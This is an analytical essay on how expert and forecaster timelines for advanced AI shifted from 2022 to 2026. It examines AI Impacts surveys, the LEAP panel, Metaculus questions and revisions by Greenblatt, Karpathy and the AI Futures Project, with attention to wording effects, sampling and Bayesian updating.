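The median date in the 2022 survey was 2060 according to AI Impacts and 2059 according to Portfolio. The first survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, had a median of 2061, so the date hardly moved in six years and then moved 18 years earlier, from 2060 to 2042, in little more than two. Between the last two surveys, it moved from 2047 to 2042. If respondents had assumed the same constant yearly chance of the event in both surveys, the median would have moved about a year later, so the five-year fall reflects a shift of about six years.

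### The same opinions with a different average

Suppose AI researchers belong to two camps and nobody changes their mind. Members of the early camp give high-level machine intelligence an 80% chance by 2042 and 85% by 2047. Members of the late camp give it 20% and 25% by the same years. If the early camp makes up 42% of respondents, the average probability reaches 50% in 2047. If it makes up half of them, the average reaches 50% in 2042. An increase of eight percentage points in the early camp's share of respondents is therefore enough to produce the whole five-year fall.

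Researchers differ in ways that could have this effect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents in 2023, but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part. If participation had been equal, the 2023 date would have been somewhat earlier.

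The 13-year fall from 2022 to 2023 is harder to interpret. In the fourteen months between the surveys, AI Impacts expanded its invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six, which nearly quadrupled the sample. Two of the added conferences cover a wider range of AI topics than the original pair. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, which gave respondents news to react to. The published medians do not separate the effect of the news from that of the new venues. A fair test of the news's effect would compare only authors from the original two venues.

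The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 one, so a change of venues can't explain the five-year fall in the median date. The comparison has smaller problems. A third fewer of the invited people replied, and each survey invites people who published in a particular year, so the pool changes. The pool probably also lost some researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think it under-represents these researchers because their companies have published less and less at these venues. If company researchers expect earlier dates, as the interviews suggest but do not establish, having fewer of them in the pool would make the median date later, so it can't explain the fall.

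Grace's team takes more care over who responds than most teams that survey AI researchers. It pays participants, describes the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and looks up details of people who did not reply. In 2023, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. These measures limit some kinds of bias, but the team cannot learn what the 85% or 90% who never reply think about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a broader concern that surveys of the field may over-represent people who are optimistic about its potential. That bias would make every survey's date too early, but it would affect the change between surveys only if it grew or shrank.

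Curve fitting could also move the average forecast without anyone changing their mind. The curve that AI Impacts uses has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He also found that most of the original fits were acceptable, and that refitting the 2023 answers with curves that pass through every point barely changed the average.

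The choice of what to average matters much more. For the all-tasks question, the median answer to "how many years until a 50% chance" was 20, but the arithmetic mean was 1,310 because a few people entered enormous numbers. For all occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead of years, but an average of 50% may not match anyone's view. The probabilities people gave for full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so the 50% date depends heavily on how many people are in each cluster.

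### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, a second version of the main question, about when "full automation of labor" would arrive. This is the point when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Consistent answers would therefore put full automation at about the same date as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. In 2023 the average date given for full automation was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

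The two questions also differ slightly beyond their definitions. Only the all-tasks question asks respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and people who get the occupations question first consider several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. The 2024 survey paper calls the reason for the gap unclear, as Portfolio reports, and suggests that definitions and wording explain part of it.

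Asking for years instead of probabilities also changes the answer. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Those asked for the probability within a fixed number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063.

| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, 2023 survey against 2024 survey | 5 years |
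| All tasks, 2022 survey against 2023 survey | 13 years |
| All tasks in 2023, asking for years against asking for probabilities | about 20 years |
| All tasks against all occupations, 2024 survey | 56 years |
| All tasks against all occupations, 2023 survey | 69 years |

The gap between two ways of describing nearly the same milestone was thus about eleven times the latest change between surveys. The change could still be real, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from one survey to the next, and a constant distortion cancels out when the surveys are compared. The date for occupations also came forward both times, by 48 years and then by 18. Respondents who saw different questions therefore moved in the same direction, as one would expect if opinion had really shifted.

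The gap shows that most respondents have no settled date in mind. They produce one when asked, and the question's wording affects what they picture. An impressive new chatbot might also affect what they picture by making it easier to imagine machines doing "every task", so even a real change in the answers could partly reflect a change of mood.

Readers mostly hear about only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends treating the questions as two framings of one milestone and pooling the answers with equal weight, which moves the 2023 median from 2047 to 2073. Nearly all of that shift comes from including the answers about occupations. Pooling stops people from choosing the date they prefer, but it averages two answers that cannot both be right. The 2073 median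 also depends on the equal weighting. Adamczewski would rather report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Answers from December 2024

The 2042 date became public in September 2026, 21 months after people answered the survey. Grace described the results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, when the answers were ten months old. Between the survey and its publication, other forecasters moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again. Those changes can't have influenced the answers, so the survey should be placed before them in a timeline of forecasts, despite its later publication.

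A reader of Portfolio's article could easily miss this. The article appeared on 4 October 2026, after several weeks of public warnings from people at AI companies, and presents the survey as a measure of how widely other researchers share their fears. Portfolio does state when the survey took place, and says that the age of the data doesn't make it less important. That may be fair for the long-standing concern about risk that the article describes, but not for a forecast of dates, because nobody who answered in December 2024 had seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

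AI Impacts collected the answers to the earlier survey in October 2023 and posted them in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but the journal version didn't come out until 2025. Someone who goes by the journal's date will think the opinions are two years newer than they are. The delay also keeps old numbers in use. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cited the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, although researchers had given the answers behind the 2042 date sixteen months earlier.

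A quick poll avoids the delay but may be hard to compare with other surveys. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. That puts the median within five years, compared with 18 years in the AI Impacts survey. But Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far lower bar than the AI Impacts definition of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The sample was also small and included people who had contributed only to preprints. The poll is therefore weak evidence that opinion moved between 2024 and 2026, and it can't be used to estimate how far.

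### What a five-year fall is worth

Here too, a shift of several years in the median reflects a modest change in probability. By AI Impacts' method, the 2023 forecast rose from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, an average of just under two percentage points a year. That implies roughly 41% for 2042, or a little more if the curve was already flattening. The 2024 survey's figure for 2042 was 50%, so respondents in December 2024 gave high-level machine intelligence by 2042 a chance up to nine points higher, on average, than respondents fourteen months earlier.

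Published researchers as a group had probably become somewhat more confident of an early date by the end of 2024. The venues and questions had stayed the same, and the dates for both tasks and occupations had moved earlier. The survey doesn't show that a typical researcher's estimate moved by five years, because it didn't compare anyone's answer with their own earlier one.

Whether this shift should change the reader's own forecast depends on what the researchers knew that the reader did not. They had mostly seen the same public models and benchmark results as the reader, who should not count that evidence twice. But researchers also know things from their own work that the public doesn't, and the survey gives the reader new evidence to the extent that this knowledge changed their forecasts. The survey did not ask them how much of the change came from each source.

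The researchers' disagreement is another reason for a small update. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Grace accepts that individual forecasts this far apart must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined judgement could still be good. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. They could be wrong in either direction, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts have tended to underestimate progress when answering recent, shorter-range questions.

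### A panel that answers more than once

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's first AGI dates, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The answers were published much sooner after collection than those in the AI Impacts survey, but some still became outdated quickly. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon for a new model that was already close to what the median expert expected for the end of the year.

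The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard for each task but does not require success in every occupation.

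Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave a date assuming this happens, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates exclude the 20% chance that it doesn't happen. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

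| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional median is therefore about 2057. This is only an approximation because it treats the panel's medians as if they came from one person, but quoting 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance puts their forecast about seven years too early.

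The condition can also move the date in a misleading direction. Suppose the experts raise their probability that AGI will eventually arrive from 80% to 90%, with all ten extra percentage points falling after 2065. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2039, 2050 and 2065 stay the same. But the conditional median is now the year in which the overall probability reaches 45% instead of 40%, so it moves from 2050 to nearly 2054. A journalist would report longer timelines, although nobody had lowered the probability of AGI by any date.

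LEAP's date is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' 2042. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and must be cheaper than people, so it should arrive later than LEAP's AGI. Yet the surveyed researchers expected it eight years earlier than LEAP's experts expected AGI, and about fifteen years earlier once the condition is removed. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it, which could take years after the technology works and may explain some of the difference. The rest could come from who was asked or how the answers were combined. The two dates therefore don't show that experts lengthened their timelines between 2024 and 2026.

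When a survey asks the same people twice, new members can't explain a change in the average. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked its panel in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

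The matched answers show that about 74% of the panel stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Two separate samples would have shown the small rise in the average, but not how many people had moved in the opposite direction.

Comparing forecasts from the same 264 people doesn't show whether they responded to evidence or to mood, since they could all have followed the same change of tone in the news. It does provide the kind of record needed for Augenblick and Rabin's test, but so far there are only two forecasts per panelist, on a question about AI's impact in 2040. The panel has given its AGI dates only once.

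## The lengthening of timelines in late 2025

Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey behind the 2042 date in December 2024, just as opinion was starting to shift faster. OpenAI had released o1, the first reasoning model, that September, and in December it showed results from a stronger one, o3. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, whereas earlier chatbots began answering almost at once. OpenAI trained this ability with reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a maths or coding problem, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

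Peter Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that o3's results far exceeded expectations, although its eventual release was underwhelming by comparison. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In March Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats that prediction sceptically.

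By October the mood had reversed. Wiblin set out the reasons in January 2026 but was not confident in his explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when the gains from an old method ran out. Some of the reasons were new results, and others were old worries that people had begun to take more seriously. Both can justify a later forecast, but a new result is easier to judge because we can ask how likely it was under each rival hypothesis.

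### Weak transfer to messy tasks

Many people had hoped that RL on maths and code would also make models better at tasks without easily checked answers, such as booking flights and organising events. Teaching models to follow instructions had already made them better at nearly everything users asked of them. During 2025, however, models got much better at maths, logic and coding but remained poor at these practical tasks, which suggests that the new training mainly improved the skills it targeted.

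The two hypotheses predicted different results, so this was evidence. It rules out one route to early AGI but has little bearing on the others. If a forecaster gave strong transfer a 20% chance, and thought AGI by 2030 was 60% likely with it and 20% without, her overall probability would be 28%. It would fall to 20% once she gave up on strong transfer. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his own timeline for this reason.

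In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord suggested why transfer might be weak. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. In RL on a long problem, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit, indicating whether its answer was right. On tasks like METR's, it might write a million tokens for that one bit. The most a model can learn per unit of computation is therefore a thousand to a million times lower in RL than in next-token prediction.

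Ord guessed that the loss would show up as narrower ability. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once used RL to build a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. He predicted that new models would less often surprise their makers with skills nobody had trained. He also pointed out that his figures are upper limits on learning, that graded marks could supply more than one bit, and that much of the information in internet text is worth very little.

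Weak transfer delays AGI only to the extent that companies can't train the missing skills directly. Anthropic's newest agents seemed to work more independently around the end of 2025, and Wiblin attributed any such gain to training on that kind of work. A forecaster could accept everything Ord said about transfer and still expect fast progress if she thought companies could produce suitable training tasks quickly enough.

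### The cost of thinking for longer

Reasoning models improved partly because training made them better at reasoning and partly because they spent longer on each question. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer thinking costs money every time somebody uses the model. If longer thinking explained most of the gains, much of the progress since o1 came from a one-off increase in spending that companies could not keep repeating.

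In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains due to better training from those due to extra thinking. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed it started from. He plotted the reasoning model's score on each benchmark against the length of its chain of thought. The earlier model fell a little below the resulting line, and he attributed this gap to better training. He attributed the rest of the improvement, which came with chains up to 30 times longer, to extra thinking.

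| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition maths | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition maths | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The method covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord accepts that a straight line exaggerates the last figure, because scores cannot go below zero. The percentages also separate training from longer thinking too cleanly. RL training taught the model to use such long chains, so some of the credit for longer thinking belongs to the training.

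More RL looked like an inefficient alternative. In two charts OpenAI had published for o1, about 100 times more thinking raised the score on a maths test from about 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, inferred that RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so 10,000 times more RL matches 100 times more thinking. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training computation. Other estimates equate that to about 1,000 times more thinking, which by Ord's rule would take a million times more RL to match.

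Companies had gained a lot from RL because they started with so little of it. Raising RL spending from 1% to 10% of the original training cost adds only about 9% to the total. Once RL costs as much as the original training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

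If Ord was right, the cost of AI should have risen towards the cost of a person doing the same work, and progress should have slowed as the gap closed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord identified the comparison between AI and human costs as what was missing from METR's time-horizon graph. In January Wiblin said that some agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer.

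But a model may also use more computation because it is doing a larger task, as Ryan Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $3. If the model later does a ten-hour task for $30, the person would charge $1,000, so the model still costs 3% as much. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had been of this kind. His graphs used invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they were not evidence for his suspicion.

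Redwood, an AI safety organisation, later analysed the costs on METR's tasks, and Wiblin reported in July 2026 that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. This is consistent with models taking on bigger jobs, and suggests that costs are not about to overtake wages. He withdrew part of his January argument and no longer expects the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years. At 3%, a company could let a model think for about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. However, Redwood's result covers only one benchmark, and METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

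Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) had raised different objections in February. The price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, so what is too expensive at launch soon becomes affordable. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard maths problems. By December a newer one needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch also doubted the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord had read it off charts with few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better algorithms can make RL much more efficient. Its evidence for those efficiency gains came from much smaller training runs, however, and small, cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in use.

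In February, 80,000 Hours updated Wiblin's January piece to include a further objection from researchers. Older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, and RL had raised that limit to hours. Measuring how efficiently a model improves at tasks it can already sometimes do does not capture this change.

Ord's breakdown of the gains for Sonnet 3.7 may still be right, but it is now weaker evidence of a general slowdown. Wiblin lists the correction among his reasons for moving to an earlier date in 2026. This is consistent, because he had lengthened his timeline partly because of the cost argument and is now undoing that part of the change. Someone who never accepted the argument has no such change to undo, so its failure is no reason for her to shorten her timeline.

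### No learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June that large companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because the companies were stubborn. A major reason, he argued, was that the models lacked continual learning, the ability to improve with experience on the job. A new employee becomes much more useful over the first few months, while a model levels off almost immediately. Patel also observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted.

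Models also lacked continual learning at the start of 2025, when forecasters were moving their dates earlier. The new evidence was that outsiders saw little progress on it during the year. How much that matters depends on how likely a forecaster had thought a breakthrough was. If she had given it a 10% chance in a world with early AGI and a 5% chance in a world without, seeing no breakthrough lowers her odds of early AGI by only about 5%. A much larger revision would have to come from reconsidering an old fact, as most of Cotra's 2022 revision did, and would need an argument that AGI requires continual learning.

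Sales growth in 2025 also counts against the popular claim that AI was useless. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold during the year, to about $30 billion. This does not refute Patel's complaint about usefulness, because customers can pay for something that falls far short of a human employee.

### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's update

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and much of the public considered it a failure. But its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was in line with the faster trend that had begun in 2024. Users had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, but they had already seen part of the improvement in o1 and o3.

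GPT-5 should have landed below the trend if AI progress had hit a wall, and above it if RL had set off a new acceleration. A result on the trend counts against both, so forecasters who had expected an acceleration had reason to lengthen their timelines, and those who had expected a wall had reason to shorten theirs. The disappointed reviews were further evidence only where they described failures that benchmarks miss.

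The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) hardly changed, moving from 2 May 2027 three weeks before the release to 19 April 2027 three weeks after it.

Greenblatt published his own revision that month on Redwood Research's website. He said GPT-5 was mostly an occasion for writing up the year so far. In January he had thought RL might cause a burst of progress, with models reaching an eight-hour time horizon by about August. The horizon had instead been doubling roughly every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and even that speedup might have been a one-time jump when o3 came out.

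| Full automation of AI research by | His probability in January 2025 | In August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The first row implies a likelihood ratio of about one half for full automation by 2029. His probability for the four years from 2029 to 2033 rose from 25% to 30%. The rise fits another of his reasons, that a year of solid progress made AI less likely to level off soon after GPT-4.

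Greenblatt's update is a good model because it includes an expectation that could have failed in either direction. If he had given the burst a one in three chance in January, his 25% should have risen to 45% if the burst came and fallen to 15% if it didn't, since a third of 45% plus two thirds of 15% is 25%. He gave no probability for the burst, but he called it fairly plausible. He also forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years. By July 2026 Wiblin put the doubling time at about four months, so Greenblatt's forecast was too cautious for the first year.

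### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI with quite different criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system must, among other tests, solve maths problems from the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus requires the system to be unified enough to, for example, discuss its own reasoning on an exam problem, which rules out a collection of separate programs joined together. A direct demonstration would settle the question. The "first general AI system" must pass harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio as they try to expose it as a machine.

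The July 2026 dates below come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

| Question | When members forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| | 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| | 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| | January 2026 | November 2033 |
| | 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |

Taken at face value, the forecast dates for the two milestones had moved in opposite directions by July 2026. The date for the easier milestone was 16 months later than in the previous August, though some of that change may have happened in the last months of 2025. The date for the harder one was 13 months earlier than in January.

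The passage of time without weakly general AI arriving explains most of the lengthening. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus members gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. When it had not arrived by the January date, the first quarter of the distribution was ruled out. The new median was then the old 62.5% point, halfway in probability between the old median and the upper quartile, which falls in mid to late 2028. By late July 2026, about 36% of the original distribution had been ruled out, and the same calculation gives a median between early and mid-2029.

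The members' actual median was August 2028. Waiting alone would have made it later still, so other things they learned or felt in those eleven months brought the date forward by perhaps six to eleven months. This estimate assumes that probability was spread smoothly between the quartiles. Some of the 25% for the last months of 2025 may also have come from old forecasts that members had not revisited, in which case waiting accounts for less of the change.

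The same correction makes the 2026 shift on the harder question larger. If the yearly chance were constant, six months passing without the event would have moved the median from November 2033 to about May 2034. It moved to October 2032, about a year and a half earlier than that. With this correction, the 2026 forecasts for both questions probably shifted toward earlier dates.

### What the AI 2027 authors revised

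In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. On 31 December the group released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that it had moved its predicted date for the end of the world to a later one. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (*Inc.*, 2026) claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted humanity's destruction by April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

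The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the medians both men had given for AGI as Kokotajlo defines it.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
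| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year both men thought most likely, but it was neither man's median. Several papers compared that year with an output of the new model, which was a different statistic. Several also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's own, although the site was using Lifland's assumptions at the time and was labelled accordingly. The 2034 date in *Inc.* probably has the same origin. The group has since switched the site's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

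Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April, not the seven years the headlines implied. Up to nine months of that shift could be due to the nine months that had passed. His most likely year had moved even less, from 2027 to 2028, if one uses the figure Ord gives in *Broad Timelines*.

The new model was a separate change. It accounts for AI research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which the earlier model left out, and Wiblin says this added one to two years. The forecasters also adjust the model's output. Lifland's median for when AI could replace a company's software engineers is about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI is about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. A correction to the model can therefore change its forecast and the forecaster's own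 by different amounts.

Their written reasons show that both evidence and the people around them influenced their forecasts. Lifland moved to 2032 in December 2024 partly because AI systems had scored higher than he would have guessed on a test of research engineering. He attributed an earlier move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when most people's dates were still getting earlier. He credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work, and added that he was probably receptive to it because gains from the original kind of training had slowed. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

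## The shortening of timelines in early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while many forecasters were still moving their dates later. It worked well as a coding agent, able to carry a programming job through many steps while running and correcting its own code. Wiblin reports that tens of thousands of programmers spent December saying they could now leave it to do substantial projects alone. He had just finished his explanation of why timelines were getting longer, and he later called that explanation possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

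Nobody outside the companies had seen progress on continual learning or the other obstacles that people had blamed in 2025. As far as Wiblin could tell, more data, computation and RL had been enough. That counts against the claim that useful coding agents required a breakthrough, though AGI might still require one.

### What Karpathy learned in two months

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, became the best-known example of the change in opinion. In October 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to get agents right, meaning agents that you would hire like an employee or an intern. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

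He already used coding agents every day, but they had helped little with nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot. His design was unusual, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He called the state of the art "slop" and said that autocomplete suited him best for now.

In *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (26 December 2025), Karpathy compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool that had arrived without a manual. The following month, he said he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December, as reported in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026).

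Karpathy's reversal was smaller than it looked, because his ten-year forecast was about agents that could replace an employee, while his later posts were about tools he supervised himself. He could have changed his mind about whether the tools were worth using and consistently kept the forecast. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had pointed out in October that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of "agent". Karpathy still advised programmers to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they built on wrong assumptions and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

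He did change his mind on that narrower question, and he had new models to base the change on. But he may also have been judging agents on a different kind of task, which matters because they struggle most with unusual code like nanochat's, and he had two more months of practice. His reports don't show how much each of these contributed.

They also don't show that AI progress had sped up. Willison (2026) described the November models as incrementally better in a way that crossed "an invisible capability line". For example, suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It finishes the whole job without an error 37% of the time. If the error rate per step halves, that rises to 61%. Suppose also that the job takes an hour by hand, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 25 minutes, and that the programmer has to do the job by hand if the agent fails.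 Delegating then takes 63 minutes on average with the old agent and 49 with the new one. A programmer who chooses the faster option will go from never delegating such jobs to always delegating them, after a fairly ordinary improvement.

First-hand use is still evidence of how well models do real work, which benchmarks had missed. The complaint in 2025 was that models scored well on tests but did poorly at work. A skilled programmer who hands most of his work to an agent is a counterexample. What he does is better evidence than how amazed he is, because he has to deal with any faults in the code. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) reported writing his last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming.

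A thousand such reports should move a forecast much less than a thousand independent observations would, because impressed users post more than unimpressed ones and most of them were impressed by the same few models. People also misjudge their own productivity. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Karpathy gained more from taking on projects he would otherwise have skipped than from working faster.

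Coding was also the skill that AI companies had worked on hardest, so good coding agents were fairly likely even in a world where AGI is far off. The forecaster from the first section gives the fast, medium and slow worlds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. If she had thought such agents 80%, 65% and 50% likely by the end of 2025 in those worlds, their arrival would raise her probability for the fast world only to 37%. Only a much larger gap between those likelihoods would justify a dramatic change in her forecast.

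### The AI Futures update of April 2026

The AI Futures Project gave its reasons in enough detail for an outsider to examine. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder (AC) milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

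They listed four main reasons, which differ in kind.

| Stated reason | Kind of reason | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| They switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Changed instrument | METR publishes its data and analysis code |
| They added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data | The measured horizons and their error bars |
| They cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Re-estimate | The fit, given a choice of models and starting year |
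| Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon needed for AC from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 impressed him | Judgement | Very little until a company comes close to AC |

The change of task set deserves the most attention because it altered the measured trend without any model improving. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and remeasured 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the line between the early and recent models steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024, but stayed at 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

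The old figure since 2023 is 5.4 months, almost exactly the 5.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. The new figure is 4.3 months, which falls between their revised estimates. The new tasks alone could therefore explain most of the revision, although the forecasters also cite the new models and a closer analysis of the existing data.

A better way of measuring progress is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast, as Cotra's correction of hardware prices was. METR considers the new task set an improvement, but also thinks that its tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* called the faster estimates the most relevant news from the update for people who follow AI. The revision corrects an estimate of how fast AI had been improving for years, but a reader could easily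 take the faster estimates as a sign that AI had sped up that winter.

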